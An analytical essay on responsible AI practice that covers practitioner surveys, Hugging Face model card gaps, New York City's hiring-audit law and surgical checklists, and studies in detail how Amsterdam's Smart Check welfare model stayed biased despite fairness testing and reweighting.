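*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build AI in companies, published up to August 2025. Before about 2023, many practitioners had not thought of fairness as relevant to their work. Some discovered bias by chance, or looked for it only after a public complaint. More recent studies describe greater awareness, specialist jobs and routine fairness tests. A few companies include good documentation in employees' performance targets. Early research on fairness checklists found that teams rarely used them, but a 2024 study found data scientists and product managers adapting checklist items to their own work.

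More than 120 of the same studies report that practitioners lack the knowledge or training to do this work well, and more than 120 report that companies give it lower priority than building and launching products. Over 100 report that the guidance is too general for the job. For instance, a team that builds a chatbot may find that its fairness software was designed for models that sort people into categories.

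Poorly trained practitioners can draw false reassurance from a useful tool. In one study, practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then chose some to argue that their model was fair. In another, practitioners tried to remove bias by deleting sex from the inputs. Deleting an attribute may not remove bias, since the health cost algorithm did not use race as an input and still underestimated the needs of Black patients.

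This review is a better guide to what practitioners say than to what they do. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, with an average of 27 participants, and only two studies ran controlled experiments. People who agree to discuss responsible AI with a researcher probably care about it more than their colleagues do, and they may also have learned since 2019 which answers sound good. One researcher partly avoided the problem of changing samples by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. These practitioners thought companies had come to take AI ethics more seriously, but this was still their impression.

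The counts also do not measure how common a problem is across the industry, since 120 papers may describe similar people at a few large companies. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published studies of the kind they reviewed. Most of the research concerns older predictive models, so it is unclear how far the improvements extend to companies such as OpenAI.

### Half-finished model cards

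Documents can be used to check what people tell interviewers. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined 74,970 models that developers had shared on Hugging Face by October 2022. Only 32,111 (43%) had a model card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used keywords to identify the cards' sections.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
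|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

In their model cards, developers mostly described how they had built a model and left out where it might fail. Popular models had better cards, but most of those still lacked a section on limitations. About 85% of the sections on environmental impact came from software that had trained the model and filled in part of the card automatically, so developers could have a completed section without thinking about the answer.

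The time needed to write a model card doesn't fully explain the gaps. An AI researcher at Hugging Face wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models in about 40 minutes each. Liang and colleagues compared these models' downloads with those of 92 similar models. Weekly downloads rose by 29% for one group of 16 models, but for the other 26 they changed no more than in the comparison group. This gives developers only a weak commercial reason to write a card, and downloads don't show whether anyone used a model more safely.

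*Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) found that 66% of about three million models had a card by September 2026, but it checked only that the file existed. The contents of the cards may not have improved much. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used a program to extract information about 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. It found documented limitations for about 17% of them and a safety risk assessment for about 10%. The share with documented limitations is almost the same as in 2022, although the 2022 study chose its models differently and a program can miss information in an unusual place.

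The EU AI Act has had little visible effect on documentation either. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found a relevant mention of it in 1,394 of 4.2 million cards for models, datasets and applications. Most mentions stated that the owner complied or that users were responsible, and few explained how anyone had met the requirements. Many owners may have no duties under the Act, and companies may keep their legal records elsewhere, so the count doesn't measure how many obey the law.

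Developers have also begun to write ethical instructions for their AI coding agents. Gao (2026), in *Ethics by Configuration*, found statements related to ethics in 39% of 40,079 instruction files. These statements mainly concerned the software's developers and maintainers rather than the public, and whether the agents follow them remains untested.

### New York's hiring law

Deng and colleagues report that practitioners frequently point to the risk of breaking current or future regulations when they ask managers to support this work. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an annual bias audit from an independent auditor. They must also publish the results and tell candidates about the tool.

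The audit centres on the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor one and keep using the tool. The audit covers only sex and race or ethnicity. If a tool rejected older applicants, as the plaintiffs allege in the Workday case, the audit could miss it.

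Few employers have published audits. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) searched for every audit made public up to early November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies.

These figures do not prove that the other employers broke the law. The law applies only if a tool largely replaces or substantially assists human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Someone who finds no audit on a company's website can't tell whether the company uses no such tool, believes its tool is exempt, or is ignoring the law. An employer whose audit turned out badly also has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply.

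New York City did little to check whether employers complied with Local Law 144, its AI hiring law. The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Among 32 companies, the city's consumer and worker protection agency had found one possible breach, while the Comptroller's staff found 17, according to the summary of the audit in RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the city handled complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

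The city promised improvements. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the agency now has a new commissioner, more money and more staff, and algorithmic decisions are among its priorities. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools, which the law should have prompted them to do three years earlier.

Even so, the law may have changed some behaviour. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that the law led some employers to stop using such tools, even though nobody was enforcing it. Whether applicants gained depends on what replaced the tools, since hurried recruiters can also be biased and don't have to publish impact ratios.

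### The surgical checklist

Surgery has much better evidence on checklists, because hospitals count deaths and complications. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items and three pauses: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. Staff confirm aloud, for example, that they have the right patient and have given any antibiotics needed.

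*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (2009), by Alex Haynes and colleagues, compared 3,733 patients treated before eight hospitals around the world introduced the checklist with 3,955 treated afterwards. Ontario then required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals there, comparing the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with the three months after. In Norway, Arvid Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced the checklist in two hospitals, one surgical specialty at a time and in random order.

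| Study | Deaths before | Deaths after | Complications before | Complications after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals | 1.5% | 0.8% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Ontario | 0.71% | 0.65% | 3.86% | 3.82% |
| Norway | 1.6% | 1.0% | 19.9% | 11.5% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. In Norway the fall in complications was significant, but the fall in deaths was not.

Lucian Leape, a surgeon and expert on patient safety, argued in an editorial on the Ontario study that staff had probably not really used the checklist. Hospitals reported very high compliance, but staff can tick a form in seconds, while teams need training and time to learn to speak up. Observations of almost 300 operations in England support this. Sharon Pickering and colleagues (2013) found that teams attempted the pause before the first cut in 87% of them, but the final pause in only 9%.

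Another explanation is that the 2009 study overestimated the benefit. It had no comparison group, so other improvements could have contributed, and staff may have been more careful because they knew researchers were watching. Ontario's hospitals may also have had less to gain. Their death rate was already low, and many probably took most of the recommended precautions before the checklist was introduced.

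In Ontario, after adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of death were 9% lower with the checklist, with a plausible range from 20% lower to 3% higher. That range allows for a worthwhile benefit but rules out anything like the near halving of deaths in the 2009 study. The Norwegian trial is the strongest of the three because the order of introduction was random, and it suggests that a carefully introduced checklist can prevent complications. Poor use of the checklist and less room for improvement could both have contributed to the disappointing result in Ontario.

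### From the operating theatre to the data science team

If Leape is right, giving a machine learning team a form and asking for a completion rate will achieve little. The team also needs training, protected time and a moment when everyone who matters is present. Practitioners say they lack most of these. If Ontario's hospitals had little room to improve, a checklist should help most where teams now do least. For example, a hospital that has never tested its sepsis alerts on local patients would gain more than one that tests them every week.

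A surgical team also has advantages that a data science team lacks. Its members are in the room with the patient, minutes before they could cause harm, and can check whether a colleague has given the antibiotic. The person who chose a model's label may work for another company and may have left before the launch. A wrong label may harm people for years without anyone recording the harm, so managers are tempted to count completed forms instead of injuries. New York's posted audits and Ontario's reported compliance are both counts of this kind.

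A large company could run a better test by introducing a checklist to its teams in random order, as the Norwegian hospitals did with their specialties. Each team would get a practice project with a hidden fault, such as a label that records spending when the client wants to measure illness. Suppose 30% of teams normally notice the fault and the checklist raises this to 50%. The company would need about 93 teams with the checklist and 93 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few companies have that many teams to spare, so several would probably have to collaborate.

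## Can a team follow the recommended practice and still fail?

In most of the failures described so far, a team skipped an important step, such as testing a model on local people. Amsterdam's welfare department skipped very few when, between 2019 and 2023, it built Smart Check, a model to choose which welfare applications to investigate. The city consulted experts, tested the model for bias and published how it worked. In live use, the model was still biased and no better than the caseworkers whose job it was taking over.

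### How the city built Smart Check

In Amsterdam a caseworker reads each welfare application and can pass a doubtful one to investigators, who may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted a model that would help it investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of them, without bias against vulnerable groups. It projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

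An older tool, the Fraud Scorecard, had scored people by education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender. Smart Check used 15 inputs, including a person's assets, income, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The team left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can be a proxy for ethnicity. It chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that calculates a separate contribution for each input and adds them up, so staff can see what raised a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators.

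The city also assessed the model's effects on privacy and human rights, according to *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the Algorithm Register, a national list of government algorithms. An enforcement officer would check each flagged application before a colleague investigated it, and someone in another department would make the final decision. Staff had training and written instructions to keep them from trusting the model too much. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project.

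### The welfare recipients' objections

The Participation Council did not approve. Its 15 members include benefit recipients and their advocates. City staff first showed them the plan in autumn 2021. "We wanted to know, is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" one member, Anke van der Vliet, told reporters. The council persuaded the city to use fewer inputs and to drop age, but stopped taking part after six months. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

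Other advocates feared that mistakes would be harder to correct if officials could blame a computer for them. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed because its members were so afraid of another scandal. He may have been right. *Automatically disadvantaged?*, from the Max Planck Society, describes research in which even a right of appeal only slightly raised benefit recipients' trust in AI.

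But the city had asked the council how to build the model, and the council advised against building it at all. Nothing in the process obliged the city to accept that advice. Amsterdam's elected councillors had even less say, because they only heard about the pilot in March 2023, the month it was due to start.

### A test without consequences

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the flagged applications solely to check whether the model was right, so the test had no consequences for the applicants.

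The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before they automate a task. The caseworkers showed the opposite bias, more often wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives detailed figures for the first model. The city could not legally share individual records, so the reporters wrote tests for city staff to run and received only totals.

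| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate: share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share: share of all applicants whom it wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate: among applicants who needed no investigation, the share it flagged | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate: among flagged applicants, the share it flagged wrongly | 39.60% | 33.33% |

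The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures but Dutch applicants on the last, where a flag on a Dutch applicant was more often wrong.

The city decided to equalise the false positive share, so that each group would carry the same burden of needless investigations. It thought the false discovery rate focused too narrowly on efficiency. But the base rates show a flaw in the city's choice. Wrongly flagged people were 13.70% of all Dutch applicants and 25.86% of those who needed no investigation. Dividing the first figure by the second shows that 53% of Dutch applicants needed no investigation, so the base rate, the share who did need one, was 47%. The same calculation gives a base rate of 60% for non-Dutch applicants.

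Suppose the city had brought the false positive share to 14% in both groups. An applicant with nothing to investigate would then have a 26% (14/53) chance of being flagged if Dutch and a 35% (14/40) chance if non-Dutch. The model would have passed the city's test while still flagging innocent non-Dutch applicants at a higher rate.

### Why the measures cannot all be equal

The base rates also explain why the measures disagree. Let p be the base rate, s the sensitivity, f the false positive rate and d the false discovery rate. Out of N applicants, the model rightly flags s × p × N people and wrongly flags f × (1 − p) × N. The ratio of wrong flags to right ones is also d/(1 − d), so

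f × (1 − p) / (s × p) = d / (1 − d)

and therefore

f = s × p/(1 − p) × d/(1 − d)

The published figures imply a sensitivity of 44% for Dutch applicants and 59% for non-Dutch applicants. The formula gives false positive rates of 0.44 × 0.89 × 0.66 = 0.26 for Dutch applicants and 0.59 × 1.48 × 0.50 = 0.44 for non-Dutch applicants, which match the table.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this relationship in 2017, and it implies an impossibility theorem. If two groups have different base rates, and a model flags some people correctly and some wrongly in each, then its sensitivity, false positive rate and false discovery rate cannot all be the same for both groups. If s and d are the same for both, the false positive rate must differ because p/(1 − p) differs. With Amsterdam's base rates, equal s and d would make the false positive rate about two thirds higher for non-Dutch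 applicants.

The theorem doesn't imply Lighthouse Reports' stronger claim that narrowing the gap in false positive rates is mathematically guaranteed to widen the gap on another measure. Suppose better data gave the city a model with a sensitivity of 80% for both groups, and false positive rates of 10% for Dutch and 12% for non-Dutch applicants. With the same base rates, every gap would shrink.

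| Gap between the groups | First model | Invented, more accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 18 points | 10 points |
| Sensitivity | 15 points | 0 points |
| False positive rate | 18 points | 2 points |
| False discovery rate | 6 points | 3 points |

The theorem rules out closing all the gaps completely, but a team can often narrow them together by predicting more accurately.

The conflict is sharper if the team can't improve the model and only changes whom it flags. If it flags fewer non-Dutch applicants, their false positive rate falls. But those it still flags have the strongest signs of a problem, so their false discovery rate, which was already lower than that of Dutch applicants, usually falls too. Lighthouse Reports found this pattern in the city's corrected model, where the gap in false discovery rates had grown substantially.

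### Reweighting the data

The city's correction was reweighting, which makes some training examples count for more than others. Among applications that staff had judged worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the rest, it did the reverse.

*Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) sets out a standard formula that shifts the weights in the same directions. Each example's weight is the share of the data that its combination of group and label would make up if group and label were unrelated, divided by the combination's actual share. The table shows the formula applied to 1,000 invented applications.

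| Group and label | Applications | Number if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 360 | 400 | 1.11 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 440 | 400 | 0.91 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 140 | 100 | 0.71 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 60 | 100 | 1.67 |

Before weighting, 45% of the Western and 70% of the non-Western applications were worth investigating. After weighting, both figures were 50%, so inputs associated with nationality were much less useful to the model as signs of a problem.

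Reweighting can correct the data or distort it, depending on why the groups differed. If caseworkers had been too suspicious of foreign applicants, reweighting removes some of their prejudice from the data. If foreign applicants really did make more mistakes, perhaps because the forms were in Dutch, the model learns something untrue.

Ionescu and colleagues simulated the second case, where the labels are accurate, using a medical condition as the example. In one set of simulations, the condition affected 13.5% of a minority and 10% of the majority. Reweighting narrowed the gap between the groups' rates of missed cases, but about three quarters of the narrowing came from missing more cases in the minority. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a team that watched only accuracy would not have noticed the extra missed cases. Those patients would go without care. In Amsterdam, where a missed welfare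 applicant avoids an investigation, the same shift would instead favour the group with the higher base rate and put more of the burden on everyone else.

At first reweighting seemed to work. On the older applications, Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the city had tried to correct only for nationality bias. Full-time parents had already been more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting widened that gap. The city did not notice because it had not checked whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned it of this kind of harm, writing that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women.

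### The live pilot

In 2023 the city piloted the model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences. The Algorithm Register dates the pilot from April to July, and Lighthouse Reports from June to August. Pulitzer Center describes a caseworker reviewing each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' selection. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city could compare the model only with caseworkers' earlier results.

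Both accounts describe the same outcome. The model flagged more applications than caseworkers had, although the main aim was to flag fewer, and it was hardly any better than they were at picking those that needed investigating. The bias had also reversed. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch applicants.

De Koning wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, but he accepted that the city could not say for certain that it was free of discrimination. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. (*The Limits of Ethical AI*, an overview by the same newsroom, Lighthouse Reports, dates the end of the project to autumn 2024.) The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The register entry, last changed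 in September 2025, marks Smart Check as out of use but still lists equal treatment and better selection among its advantages.

### Why the earlier tests looked better

The model had learned from about 3,400 past investigations, more than half of which staff had judged worth investigating. In ordinary work, caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on a group with such a high share of suspicious cases will overestimate the risk for everyone else.

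Suppose 50% of the training cases needed investigating but only 7% of real applications do. Of 100 training cases with a score of 0.56, 56 needed investigating and 44 did not. In real use, cases that need investigating are only 7/50 as common as in training, and cases that don't are 93/50 as common. The 56 therefore becomes about 8 and the 44 becomes about 82, so a score of 0.56 would mean a risk of about 9%. To select people with a real risk of 56%, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94.

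The true share is unknown, since 7% is only what caseworkers flagged, but the calculation shows how a reasonable threshold can become far too low. Lighthouse Reports thinks raising the threshold would easily have solved the problem of too many flags. The first model's fairness figures also describe an unusually doubtful set of applications, since they imply base rates of 47% and 60%.

A higher threshold would not have fixed the label. "Worth investigating" is a judgement, and the city admitted that staff interpreted it subjectively, so the model was learning whom the city's caseworkers and investigators found suspicious. An explainable model lets reviewers see that a second address raised someone's score, but not whether officials were right to treat second addresses as suspicious.

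The reversed bias is harder to explain, because the reweighted model had treated men and women almost equally on the older applications. The applicants of 2023 may have been different, or the staff who checked the flags may have judged them differently. Chance could also have contributed. If the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean 98 wrong flags instead of 80, a gap that could easily be due to chance. If it wrongly flagged 30% of the men, the gap would be 53 people, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. Results for smaller groups, such as particular nationalities, would be even harder to judge.

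The city tested the model on old applications and then went live. It seems to have skipped one inexpensive check, which was to first run the reweighted model silently on a few months of new applications, as a hospital can with sepsis alerts. This would probably have revealed the extra flags before they affected anyone.

### Did responsible practice fail?

De Zwart believes the city used every tool that responsible AI offers, including the bias test and the human rights assessment, and still carried on with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". On this reading, the assessments mainly reassured the people who wanted to build the model. De Koning's account partly supports this, because he took the even results after reweighting as permission to continue.

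The opposite reading is that the practice worked, since a pilot has to be able to end in failure to be a useful test. The city found the first model's bias before it could hurt anyone, let outsiders examine the code, and stopped within months of the pilot. By contrast, families had suffered for years in the childcare benefits affair, and Rotterdam never ran its own script to check for bias.

I find the second reading more convincing about the harm the city avoided, but it barely addresses whether the city should have started the project. *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes officials ending the project as political pressure grew, so the city's procedures may not deserve all the credit. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, was glad of the staff's careful protocols but thought they had obscured political questions that "you cannot put into a checkbox", such as what kind of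 profiling is justified.

Stopping also had a drawback, because the city went back to its caseworkers, whose selections its own test had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, objected that going back was also a decision, though nobody treated it as one. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but had postponed it several times by mid-2025. Van der Vliet did not need the report, because the Participation Council had always said that the old system discriminated too.

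### Should a city automate this choice at all?

Amnesty International wants governments to stop using risk profiling now and the law to ban it. Van Trigt (2026), in *Amnesty International*, reports strikingly little evidence that such algorithms are effective. A Dutch state commission also concluded in 2026 that the government should give up data-driven profiling. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*, the commission would prefer officials to check people at random or check everyone. Both positions have much in common with Wang and colleagues' case against predictive optimisation. However, checking everyone would revive the burden Amsterdam had until 2007, when it visited every applicant at home.

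In Algorithm Audit's *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (2023), however, a committee that examined the inputs Rotterdam used for profiling accepted the practice under strict conditions when a city re-examines people already on welfare. The committee would allow more inputs if the city aimed less to catch people and more to help them.

Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology, takes a position between these two. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights asked her whether mathematical methods can prevent discrimination. *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (Weerts, 2026) concludes that they cannot if a team applies them without finding out why error rates differ between groups. The rates can differ because the model has too little useful data on one group, because the groups really differ, or because the labels are wrong. A method that simply equalises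 the rates treats these causes alike. It can even equalise them by making things worse for the group that was better off, without helping anyone else.

Amsterdam's reweighting fits this criticism closely. If the labels were flawed, the city needed new ones, ideally made by assessors with clear instructions on a random sample of applications. Weerts interviewed 14 data professionals in the Dutch public and semi-public sector, and some explained why such samples are hard to get. Inspectors see little point in checking people who almost certainly did nothing wrong, and if problems are rare the sample has to be large. If 7% of applications had a problem, a thousand random checks would find only about 70 of them. None of the 14 used mathematical debiasing methods, and several were reluctant to.

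The College voor de Rechten van de Mens concludes in *Samenvatting en handvatten fairness methodes* (2026) that an organisation may not use an algorithm if it selects a protected group too often without justification and nobody can find a solution. If the numbers are too small to tell whether an input discriminates, the institute advises leaving that input out.

Weerts finds it difficult to decide whether governments should stop. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, she partly agrees with Amnesty but thinks a careful team could succeed in some cases. She doubts that this would be worth the cost of the experts and the upkeep, and suggests that the money might be better spent on preventing fraud. One of her interviewees gave the example of groups that come up for checks more often because they hand in the wrong documents or don't know about a payment they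 owe. Clearer information could spare them the check.

De Zwart proposed that the city look instead for people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. Such a model could also be biased and miss the people who most need help, but someone flagged by mistake would usually get an unnecessary letter rather than a visit from an investigator.
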